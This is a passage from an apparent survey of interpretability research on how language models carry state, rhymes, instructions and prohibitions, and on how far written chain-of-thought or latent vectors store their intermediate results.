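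Goal relevance explains the widest range of results. The legality of a move in Othello can depend on discs anywhere on the board, and the permutation models had to report the whole order at every step, so the Othello and permutation models both needed a complete state. A model that will be asked about a single box, not specified in advance, does not need a complete state before the question arrives. Whether a user is logged in helps to predict the next line of the login records, so goal relevance may explain that case too, although nobody asked the model a question.

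### An experiment to separate them

The permutation models differ from the box models in several ways at once. They were trained on the task, their steps don't name the objects, and they had to give the state after every step. To separate the explanations, researchers could start with one pretrained model and the usual box texts, and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Explanation that predicts a running state |
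|---|---|
| fine-tune the model, but score only its answer to the final question | training on the task |
| write "swap the contents of Box 0 and Box 1" instead of naming objects | wording |
| put the question first | position of the question (for the box in question only) |
| fine-tune the model and score the full state after every operation | goal relevance |

In each case, researchers would alter the first operation, restore the activations for longer and longer parts of the text, and measure how far the effect had spread in each layer. Probes at every operation and layer would show whether the state is available before the end. The comparison between the two fine-tuned models matters most, because they would be trained on the same texts and differ only in when they need the state. If both developed a running state, practice alone would be enough to produce one. If only the model that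 needs the state at every step developed one, that requirement would be the more likely cause.

The test of wording is harder to carry out because gemma-4-26b already fails at three swaps without written steps, and the sequential and associative algorithms make almost the same predictions for one or two swaps. Researchers would need a pretrained model that can follow at least four swaps without written steps.

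## How models carry a rhyme or an instruction through the text they write

Unlike the tasks about boxes and swaps, where a model has to keep track of facts the text has already given, a rhyme or an instruction constrains text the model has yet to write. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the second has to end in a word like "night", and each earlier word in the second line makes some endings easier and others harder. Even if a model represents the rhyme from the start of that line, the representation might not influence the words before the ending.

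### Planning and improvisation

A model can produce a rhyme in two ways. It can improvise, writing the line word by word and choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it can plan, choosing a likely last word first and then writing a line that leads to it. Both methods can produce good couplets, so the finished text doesn't show which one the model used.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, plans its rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To read its activations, they used a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that imitates a model's feed-forward layers with a very large number of units, called *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many stand for something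 a person can recognise. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that this changes the middle of the line as well as the last word. If the model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, there would be no reason for "like a starving" to disappear. When Lindsey and colleagues injected a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model ended its line with "green".

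Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, reports that the intervention worked only at the line break and that, in a random sample of 25 poems, an injected word ended the line 70 percent of the time. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Either the transcoder missed some plans, or the model doesn't always plan. The model and its transcoder are closed, so researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment and have looked for the same mechanism in open models.

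### What counts as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In *forward planning*, a representation causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the later word fits into. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" next with or without the representation, so this is only forward planning.

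Predicting a model's later words with a probe is not enough to show that the model planned them. A probe could also predict the later numbers when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning.

In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, the model has to plan only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". They tested five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases where it was correct. Switching off the features for the planned word made models worse at producing "an" but hardly affected "a", which is much more common and may need no plan. Strengthening these features fivefold produced "an" more often, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which usually failed to write "an"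 when they should.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, with no reasoning back from the noun to its article. When they froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the effect became much weaker. The planned word therefore acts mostly through other features, such as those that favour "an".

### Couplets in open models

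A rhyme is a harder test because the constraint applies several words later. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines and traced how the models completed the couplets. The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound are active. Attention then copies the rhyme features forward to the second line.

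At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the original rhyme and added those for another. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40 percent of second lines took the new rhyme, compared with about 60 percent that rhymed correctly without any edit, so these models plan forward. To test backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under the edit. They had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme when writing the edited line, that line should have been easier to finish, but the model succeeded about equally often with both.

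Maar and colleagues found more evidence of backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models by adding, at a single token, the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes. For example, steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed its line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

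Their test of backward planning removes the first line. For example, they delete "trick" from the second line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" and have the model complete what is left, with no indication that it comes from a poem. If the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, the model should often produce a word with the same rhyming sound. All 23 models did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led up to the original one.

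The two results can both be right if the plans are short. In "sun and", the word "and" already favours "rain", so a model that starts preparing two words before the end would pass Maar and colleagues' test. They also found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry much of the rhyme information but usually affect the prediction only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features in the larger Qwen3 models that prepare for a short phrase such as "in the night". The methods also differ, and Hanna and Ameisen's edit may have left part of the original rhyme in place because their rule for picking out rhyme features misses many of them.

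### Information at the line break

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its planned rhyme at the line break. The last word of the first line, "fright", determines the rhyme, so changing the vector at that word is much like changing the word itself, and would affect even a model that didn't plan ahead. The line break has no sound of its own, so if the rhyme depends on the vector there, the model must have copied information about the rhyme to that position before starting the second line.

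In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word that the model would write, on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. On ordinary text, probes for a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The larger models therefore encode something about the rhyme at the line break.

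To test whether the models use it, Ma and Rui ran them on pairs of texts that differ in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear" instead of "fright". They copied the vectors at one token from the second text into the first and counted how many completions rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the percentage of completions with the new rhyme when they copied the vectors in all layers.

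| Model | Copied at last word of first line | Copied at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break. In the other models, a probe can read the rhyme there, but the model takes it from the rhyme word. When Ma and Rui copied one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, changes at the rhyme word stopped affecting the rhyme around layer 30, just as changes at the line break began to affect it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of this shift. Copying only what they carry from the rhyme word to the line break changed 57 percent of the rhymes, compared with 63 percent for the whole vector in the best layer. These figures come from only five pairs of texts, but the contrast with the other models is very large. The experiment measured only the rhymes, so it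 doesn't show that the information at the line break shapes the rest of the line.

Jacopin's stress test covers four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin injected features for a new rhyme word at the line break, they had no effect on the rhyme. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, however, the injected word "around" became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, as in "Around the beach he soon found out". The intervention was strong, but it acted on the next word and had worn off by the end of the line.

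The success rate in this experiment can also mislead. The number of lines that ended in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 of 720, but some of those lines just repeated "around" at the end. Among lines that did not contain the injected word, the number fell from 17 to zero.

Jacopin chose features by the words they make more likely, so the search could have missed a plan stored in some other form. A second test avoids this problem by replacing the whole vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin says the result limits where the Claude finding applies but doesn't refute it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger.

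The studies agree that most open models do not use a plan at the line break. Two groups found an exception in Gemma 3 27B, and Maar and colleagues found another in Gemma 2 9B. Size alone can't explain the exceptions, because Gemma 2 9B has the mechanism and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B lacks it. The main tests on both Gemma models measured the rhyme sound, whereas the features in Claude stood for particular words such as "rabbit". The finding that a specific last word, chosen at the line break, shapes the whole line has not carried over to open models in general. Most of them handle a rhyme much as the on-demand view predicts, by looking back at the word that sets the rhyme when they need it.

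### A digest of the instruction

Unlike a rhyme, an instruction such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly" contains no single word that determines the answer. The model could combine the words of the instruction as soon as it has processed them, or only once it reaches the name of the animal.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, tested this on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They replaced the instruction with a meaningless filler token, so that the prompt contained the animal but no instruction. They then copied in the vector from the full stop at the end of the real instruction. The model had processed that full stop before the animal, so the vector could contain information only about the instruction. The right answer moved up in the model's ranking of possible next words, so the model must form a usable summary of the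 instruction before it processes the animal.

Copying the vector from two layers at once often improved the result by more than the sum of the improvements from copying each layer separately. The measure, one divided by the rank of the right answer, could explain part of this, since moving from rank 100 to rank 10 adds only 0.09, while moving from rank 10 to rank 1 adds 0.9. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw similar effects in the answer's raw score, so the layers probably work together. A researcher who patches one layer at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that a representation has no effect.

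Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced how information reaches the answer. Different instructions activate similar attention heads in the early layers but different ones in the later layers. They conclude that the digest determines which circuit processes the query. The models form such digests even before they are trained to follow instructions, but the researchers argue that only this training lets the digests do this.

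In these tests, the instruction always comes first and requires one short answer. This resembles the experiments on lists, where a model that saw the question first checked each item as it read. The digest shows that models can prepare an instruction early, but not that they keep applying it over hundreds of words.

### Forbidden words

A prohibition creates a particular difficulty because the instruction has to name the word the model should avoid. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions that each had an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to name the capital of France without writing "Paris".

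How often the model failed depended on how likely the word was without the prohibition. Let *P*₀ be that probability. Rana fitted the formula

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 *P*₀))

which gives about 6 percent for *P*₀ = 0.1 and 39 percent for *P*₀ = 0.9. The measured rates were 5 percent for the least likely words and 44 percent for the most likely. Individual questions varied a lot around this curve.

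To find where the prohibition takes effect, Rana replaced the vector at the answer's position with the vector from a run without the prohibition. Replacements in the first 18 of the 28 layers had almost no effect. In cases where the model had obeyed, a replacement after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, which is true almost by definition because it restores the unrestricted answer. A replacement after the third-last layer raised it by at most 0.07. The last two layers can therefore suppress most of the word's probability even when the vector they receive contains no trace of the prohibition, so they must get the prohibition from earlier tokens. In this task the model seems to apply the constraint just before it answers.

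When the model disobeyed, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15. In some of these cases, the prohibition had made the word more likely, perhaps because it mentions the word. Rana found such an increase in 27 percent of failures, but also in 13 percent of successes.

This kind of comparison ruled out another possible explanation, that the model fails because it pays more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The model did so in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes.

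### Constraints that models encode but don't act on

People often leave a constraint unstated because it seems obvious. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, the short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied 100 situations of this kind in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. For each, they wrote one version where the constraint no longer applies and another that states it.

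In the first comparison, Llama-4 was right 79 percent of the time when the constraint applied but only 51 percent when it did not, so many of its correct answers may reflect a general preference for the cautious option rather than the constraint itself. Seven of the 14 models showed a gap of more than 10 percentage points in this direction.

Li and colleagues then examined two open models. Linear probes were 94.5 percent accurate at detecting whether the constraint applied in Qwen3-14B and 88 percent accurate in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied the vector at the last token of the version that states the constraint into the version that leaves it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this shifted the log-probability gap between the right and wrong answers by 6.4 in favour of the right one. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gap changed by only −0.07. Copying the same vector into the version without the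 constraint had little effect in either model.

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the constraint but does not pass it on to the decision. The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. GPT-OSS-20B was right 77 percent of the time when the constraint applied and 87 percent of the time when it did not, so something in the model must distinguish the two situations and affect its answers. Qwen3-14B, on which the patch worked, scored almost the same when the constraint applied. The patch changed only one layer at one token, and the results on instruction digests suggest that this can be too little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that changing several layers might repair GPT-OSS-20B as well.

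The versions with and without the constraint differ in wording, so a probe might learn typical signs of the rewriting instead of the constraint. Li and colleagues kept all versions of a situation together when they divided the data for training and testing. This prevents the probe from memorising situations, but it could still rely on differences in wording.

### How a base rate deflates a probe

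High probe accuracy can also mean very little if the right answers are easy to guess. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, for example, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The prompt never included this instruction, so the model had to learn the constraint from training. Agarwal then used probes to predict, from the vector at the end of the prompt, which of the five ingredients would be missing from the recipe.

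The best probe was right 83.8 percent of the time. Across all ingredients and recipes, the ingredient was missing in 65 percent of cases, so a rule that always predicted "missing" would score 65. On that comparison, the probe gains almost 19 points. But the ingredients differ greatly, and a better rule makes the same guess for each ingredient every time:

| Ingredient | Missing from recipes | Best constant guess | Accuracy of the guess |
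|---|---|---|---|
| garlic | 19% | present | 81% |
| butter | 73% | missing | 73% |
| heavy cream | 94% | missing | 94% |
| soy sauce | 72% | missing | 72% |
| sugar | 67% | missing | 67% |

The rule in the last column averages 77.4 percent without using any information from the model, so the probe's real gain is 6.4 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from soy sauce and sugar, and Agarwal points out that even this may be unrelated to the constraint. A Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce whether or not the model has been trained to avoid it, so the probe might just be detecting the cuisine.

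The probe may not even have measured the trained constraint. The fine-tuned models left out all five ingredients in roughly nine out of ten tests, yet garlic was missing from only 19 percent of the recipes the probe results are based on. It is hard to see how both figures can describe the same trained behaviour.

### Prohibitions in one reply and in a long dialogue

Behavioural tests show which constraints models still follow in longer texts, but not why. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) uses prompts that combine a writing task with a rule that a program can check, such as "use no commas", and then adds a second task, such as a maths problem. The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, after adding one such problem.

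| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| end with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| write the reply in JSON, a data format | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Models mostly followed prohibitions but often failed to meet requirements about the end or the form of the reply. According to Mittal, this is because a prohibition applies at every word, which gives the model constant opportunities to enforce it, while a closing phrase is due only once, long after the instruction. With only six prompts for each rule, the individual numbers are rough.

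The design may explain part of the difference more simply. Suppose a prompt asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then adds a maths problem. A model may end the essay with the phrase and then solve the problem. This is a reasonable reading of the prompt, but the program counts it as a failure because the phrase is not at the end of the whole reply. A ban on commas isn't ambiguous in this way. Mittal also found that compliance rose to between 90 and 100 percent when the prompt highlighted the rule and repeated a reminder at the end. But those prompts left out the original writing task, which also removes the ambiguity, so the reminder may account for only part of the rise.

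Rana's model broke a prohibition 44 percent of the time when the forbidden word was the obvious answer, while Mittal's models almost never stopped following theirs. The results probably differ because the forbidden word was harder to avoid in Rana's test. In most essays, a model can avoid a few listed words without being told to, so it can pass the test even if the instruction has no effect.

Mittal tested single replies, and the pattern could reverse in a long dialogue, with the model breaking prohibitions over many turns but still producing closing phrases. The two results would not contradict each other, because a model that breaks a prohibition in 5 percent of replies has only a 36 percent chance of completing 20 replies without a violation, even if it never gets worse at following the prohibition. To show that a prohibition decays, a study has to show that the violation rate per reply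 rises during the dialogue.

Such a rise would also be plausible, because once the model has ended several replies with a required phrase, it can copy the phrase from them without going back to the instruction. When the instruction is to avoid a word, the earlier replies give the model nothing to copy. Researchers could test this explanation by deleting the phrase from the earlier replies. If the model relies on copying, the phrase should then disappear from later replies too.

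## What written reasoning stores

A model that copies a closing phrase from its earlier replies uses its own output as a store, and written reasoning could work the same way. When a model writes out a calculation before it answers, each intermediate result becomes part of the text, and later tokens can attend to it. But the written number could also be just a copy of a value the model keeps in its activations, in which case changing the number should make little difference to the answer.

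### How a written result gets round the depth limit

Writing gets round the depth limit because the model reads each word it has written as new input, starting again at the first layer. Take 8493 × 7, worked from right to left:

| Step | Calculation | Digit written | Carry written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 × 7 + 2 = 65 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 × 7 + 6 = 34 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 × 7 + 3 = 59 | 9 | 5 |

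The product is 59,451. A model that answers immediately has to fit this whole chain of carries into its layers or find a parallel method. A model that writes down the carries needs only one small multiplication and one addition per step, and can use all its layers for each step. Pan and colleagues describe *iteration heads*, attention heads that support this process by attending to the results the model has just written and passing them to the next step.

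Pan and colleagues also report that some models can still solve problems when meaningless dots replace the steps. Dots give the model more positions at which to work in parallel and keep results in its activations. They don't let it do more steps in a row, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed and so can't carry a result back to the first layer. Pan and colleagues' explanation, that the dots add computational depth, therefore can't be quite right, and dots should not help with a long series of swaps among five objects.

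### Changing a number in the written steps

If a written number is a variable, changing it should change everything computed from it. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that they fine-tuned on two tasks. One was long multiplication. The other was to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The written steps for the grid give the best sum for each cell:

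best sum at a cell = number in the cell + larger of the best sums above and to the left

If the first two rows begin 15, 5 and 41, 61, the best sums begin 15, 20 and 56, 117.

When Zhu and colleagues trained the model to answer directly, it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. With written steps, it was almost always right. Deleting words such as "carry" from the steps and keeping only the numbers and symbols did not reduce accuracy, so the benefit came from the numbers and symbols.

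For the intervention, they changed one number in the model's own steps, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When they changed the first carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, the second step should have given 67 and the product 59,471, which is what the model wrote. Across four-digit multiplications, 7,383 of 9,999 changes (74 percent) produced the final answer that follows from the changed number. The rate for the grids was higher. The remaining 2,616 multiplications failed in these ways:

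| Failure | Cases | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| shortcut | 1,291 | ignored the changed number in an easy step |
| addition | 767 | added up the partial products wrongly |
| reconstruction | 496 | wrote a partial product that did not match its digits |
| copying | 6 | used a wrong partial product in the final sum |
| other | 56 | |

A written carry works as a variable only where the model has no shortcut to the result. In one case, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry in 7967 × 1000 from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the original product. It seems to have copied 7967 from the problem instead of assembling the answer from the digits it had written.

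The 74 percent is an uncertain measure of how much the model relies on its steps. When the model made an addition error, it may still have used the changed number. But some of the changes were to the final result, which the model only had to copy into its answer. The model was also trained on tens of thousands of examples in this exact format, and a general model that reasons in its own words may depend less on its written steps.

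The model still has to compute each value in its activations before writing it. In another version of the grid task, Zhu and colleagues replaced each written sum with a single vector that encodes its digits. Probes at the preceding token could decode the next value only from about layer 20 onward, so the model seems to compute each value just before outputting it. They then kept fewer of these vectors, so the model had to do up to three additions and comparisons between stored values. Accuracy hardly changed for one- and two-digit values but fell almost to zero for larger ones. The model can therefore do only a limited amount of computation in its activations between stored values.

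Activations can also hold information that is missing from the text. Pan and colleagues describe models that track a state with written steps and have neurons in their later layers that correspond to particular states. This circuit keeps working when some of the steps are wrong or missing. The Sudoku model likewise uses its activations to compute what follows from the moves it has written.

### How far ahead the activations reach

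If a model's activations held the whole solution in advance, the written steps would only spell it out. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for such a plan with Tele-Lens, a probe that reads the activations at each token of the reasoning. They trained the probe to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They tested two models on 12 tasks: Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks.

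In one task, the models counted through a list in writing to determine whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times. With one digit left to check, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, no better than a guess. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. The question contained the whole list, so checking the last digit ahead of time would have given the answer early, but the probe found no sign that either model had done this.

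The probe predicted the next two tokens fairly well. In the smaller model, the correct token was among its top five predictions more than half of the time. It did worse on tokens further ahead, except on tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Xu and colleagues conclude that activations mostly support the next steps and contain no precise global plan, which fits how most open models handle rhymes.

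Xu and colleagues also cite studies suggesting longer foresight, in which early activations predict later tokens, features of the reasoning to come and whether it will succeed. The findings differ partly because the tasks differ. On general-knowledge questions, Tele-Lens could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues used this to let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning when the probe's confidence was high. The model skipped it on 16.2 percent of commonsense questions and never on the counting task, and its average accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.03 points.

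A second reason is that a probe can predict a feature of the reasoning without detecting a plan. Tele-Lens predicted the length of the reasoning well on the counting task, where longer lists take longer to count. It did badly on a task of finding a route through a network, where the length depends on the route rather than the size of the input.

Xu and colleagues call the early signal for easy questions a rough impression, because the probe's answers were less accurate than the model's when it had to answer without reasoning. This comparison is less convincing because the model's later layers may use information that the probe can't read, so the probe sets only a lower limit on what the activations contain.

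### The argument that reasoning is latent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in a model's activations and treat the written steps as a partial view of it. Wang compares this position with two rivals, one that the written text carries the reasoning and another that any extra computation would be enough.

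The best argument for Wang's view is that each rival view fails to explain some of the evidence. Activations can show whether an answer is right before the model has written it out, and in the work on propositional probes they stayed correct even when the output was wrong. Neither result would be expected if the text carried the reasoning. Strengthening a few particular internal features can also improve a model's reasoning without any written steps, whereas the choice of features would not matter if only the amount of computation did.

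Wang also compared the best available method of each kind at equal computing cost:

| Task | Most accurate method | Lead over the next best, in points |
|---|---|---|
| school maths | altering activations | 1.9 |
| questions that require a written search plan | written steps | 2.3 |
| harder maths | extra computation | 3.4 |
| programming | no clear winner | 0.6 |

On school maths, corrupting the relevant activations while preserving the written steps did 4.9 points more harm than corrupting the written steps while preserving the activations. On the questions that require a written plan, corrupting the written steps did more harm, by 1.9 points.

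The comparison is not quite fair because disabling activations can also block the influence of the text, which affects later words only through activations. The greater harm from disabling them therefore doesn't show that the information wasn't stored in the text. Changing a written carry from 2 to 4 is a better test because, if the model uses the carry, its answer should change to one particular value. The finding on carries doesn't contradict Wang, who accepts that written steps matter most where a task can't be done without them. Long multiplication was such a task for Zhu and colleagues' model, but it is still unclear how much of ordinary reasoning resembles long multiplication in this way.

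### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Models that reason without words offer a more direct test. *Coconut* trains a model to use its last vector at each step as the input to the next, without producing a word in between. This avoids the depth limit, as writing does. *CODI*, a related method, trains a model to match the activations of a teacher model that writes out its steps. If the vectors hold intermediate results, replacing a model's vectors with those from another question should lead it to a wrong answer.

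In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made this swap in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions. They also swapped written steps between questions for comparison. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before and after swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with vectors, before and after swap | Answers changed |
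|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8, 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9, 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2, 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7, 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2, 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3, 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5, 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4, 71.0 | 23.1 |

Two of the models did no better than guessing among four options when they had the wrong written steps, but having the wrong vectors hardly changed accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that the model finds the answer without them.

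That is convincing for these questions, but the test was not a hard one. Exam questions like these mostly require knowledge, and Pan and colleagues report that even written steps barely help with them. A problem that needs no intermediate result can't be used to test whether a vector holds one. The comparison also favours the written steps, because steps from another question may well name an option that the model can copy.

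Arithmetic needs intermediate results. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI versions of three models by setting each of their six vectors to zero in turn. On school maths problems, this changed about 10 to 20 percent of the answers or more in several of the models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10 percent. The vectors therefore affect the answers, and more so when the task has several steps.

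Reasoning vectors don't seem to work like a sequence of written steps. Li and colleagues disturbed one step, then read out the probabilities for the right answer at each later step to measure how much they had shifted. The strongest effect was usually on the next step in models that write out their reasoning, but often several steps later in models that use vectors. In Coconut, disturbing an early vector often had the strongest effect on the last one.

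Neither study shows that a vector holds a particular value. Setting a vector to zero gives the model an input unlike any in its training, and that alone may change the answer. To show that a vector is a variable, researchers would have to replace, say, a vector that stands for 12 with one that stands for 15 and get the answer that follows from 15.

Unlike a written digit, a vector may not settle on one value. Li and colleagues applied two measures to yes-or-no questions that the models answered differently from run to run. One measure showed support for both answers until the last step, while the other showed one answer dominating from early on.

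Vectors can store numbers when training requires it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model multiplied almost as well with vectors as with written digits, but its training specified which number each vector had to encode. Coconut's training has no such target, which may be why its vectors are much harder to interpret.

### Puzzles with several solutions

Logic puzzles require a solver to keep track of several linked variables and to backtrack when a guess fails. Most puzzles have only one correct solution, so the answer gives little evidence of how a model reached it. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, used puzzles with two to six solutions, where the solution a model chooses can be a clue to how it solved the puzzle.

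Suppose Ann, Pete and Tim each have a different drink out of tea, milk and juice, and Pete doesn't have juice. This leaves four solutions. A solver that goes through the people alphabetically gives Ann tea, Pete milk and Tim juice. A solver that starts with the person who has the fewest options gives Pete tea first, then Ann milk and Tim juice. Constraint solvers often use the second method because it tends to reveal dead ends early.

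Hou and Tang gave six open models puzzles with five entities and five values, and asked for any valid solution, 32 times per puzzle. The models repeatedly gave the same solution to a puzzle. They could also find the others, since they nearly always gave a rare solution when an added clue ruled out the rest. For new puzzles, Hou and Tang fixed in advance the answers predicted by two methods, one that starts with the fewest options and one that follows name order. Where the predictions differed, the fewest-options method matched more answers in all six models, by 26 to 45 percentage points. In the three models they studied most closely, it matched 42 to 48 percent of answers, compared with 11 to 16 percent for name order.

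Hou and Tang claim only that this rule predicts which solution a model reports, not that the model runs such a search internally. This caution is justified because many different computations could produce the same favourite, and a large share of the answers looks like random choice among the valid solutions. In these puzzles, the entity with the fewest options is also usually the one the text mentions most. When Hou and Tang separated these two factors, some results supported the number of options as the explanation, but two of the four models showed no clear preference in one version. The rule also did not hold across tasks, since most models favoured the earliest time when asked to find a meeting time.

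Written reasoning matters a great deal for solving these puzzles. When Hou and Tang made four of the models answer immediately, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. Part of this drop may come from the answer format, because the researchers also limited the answer's length and supplied its beginning, which forced the models to fill in the entities in name order. Without written steps, a model can't revise an entity it has already filled in.

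In another test, they cut off the reasoning of three models at various points and had each model finish it 16 times. Typically, the model had to complete 40 to 80 percent of its reasoning before 90 percent of the continuations reached the original solution. The share reaching that solution rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first place where the model tried an assignment, such as "Suppose E4 = V2". So the solution is not fixed at the start, and a written guess may help fix it. But the model may also have settled on that guess in its activations just before writing it. Replacing V2 with another value that leads to a valid solution, as Zhu and colleagues did with carries, would show whether the rest of the search follows the written guess.

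## Whether the mechanisms carry over to new tasks and training conditions

A mechanism can be general across contents, tasks or models. It is general across contents if it works for any names and objects, as a variable must by definition. It is general across tasks if one model uses it for boxes, stories and puzzles, and across models if networks with different designs and training all develop it. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, tags from texts about coloured shapes also work in texts about capitals, which shows that a model reuses its tags across tasks. The mixture of position, name and pointer appears in 22 models, but researchers have tested it only on lists of simple facts.

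Researchers can train small networks on data they design, watch a binding mechanism develop, and find out which conditions it needs. The training data of these models was not designed to test this.

### Learning to follow chains of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and a last line that asks for the value of one variable. A shorter program of this kind would be:

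> k = 2, j = k, b = j, w = j. What is w?

The model has to go from w to j, from j to k and from k to 2. In training, the correct chain had one to four such steps. The other lines form separate chains or, like b, branch off from the correct one.

The model learned in three phases, and five more training runs with different random starts followed the same course.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
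|---|---|---|
| up to 800 | about 12% | outputs some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | about 56% | mostly outputs the digit on line 1 or 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rises above 99% | follows the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase works quite well because long chains tend to start early in the program.

Wu and colleagues traced the systematic method by patching in activations, one place at a time, from a run with a different digit at the start of the chain. In the fully trained model, the digit usually moved line by line along the chain in layers 6 to 9 and reached the variable in the question by layer 10. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the model seems to represent the digit in a similar way at each step. In chains of four steps, however, Wu and colleagues could trace the digit only as far as the second line.

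The model kept its first shortcut. When the answer was on line 1, the fully trained model still sent the digit straight to the end of the text after the first layer, and patching there worked more than 80 percent of the time throughout training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its systematic method on top of the shortcut, which it overrides only when necessary.

The model is less general than its accuracy suggests. When the answer was below line 1, the model handled programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. Testing only on programs of the usual length would not reveal this weakness.

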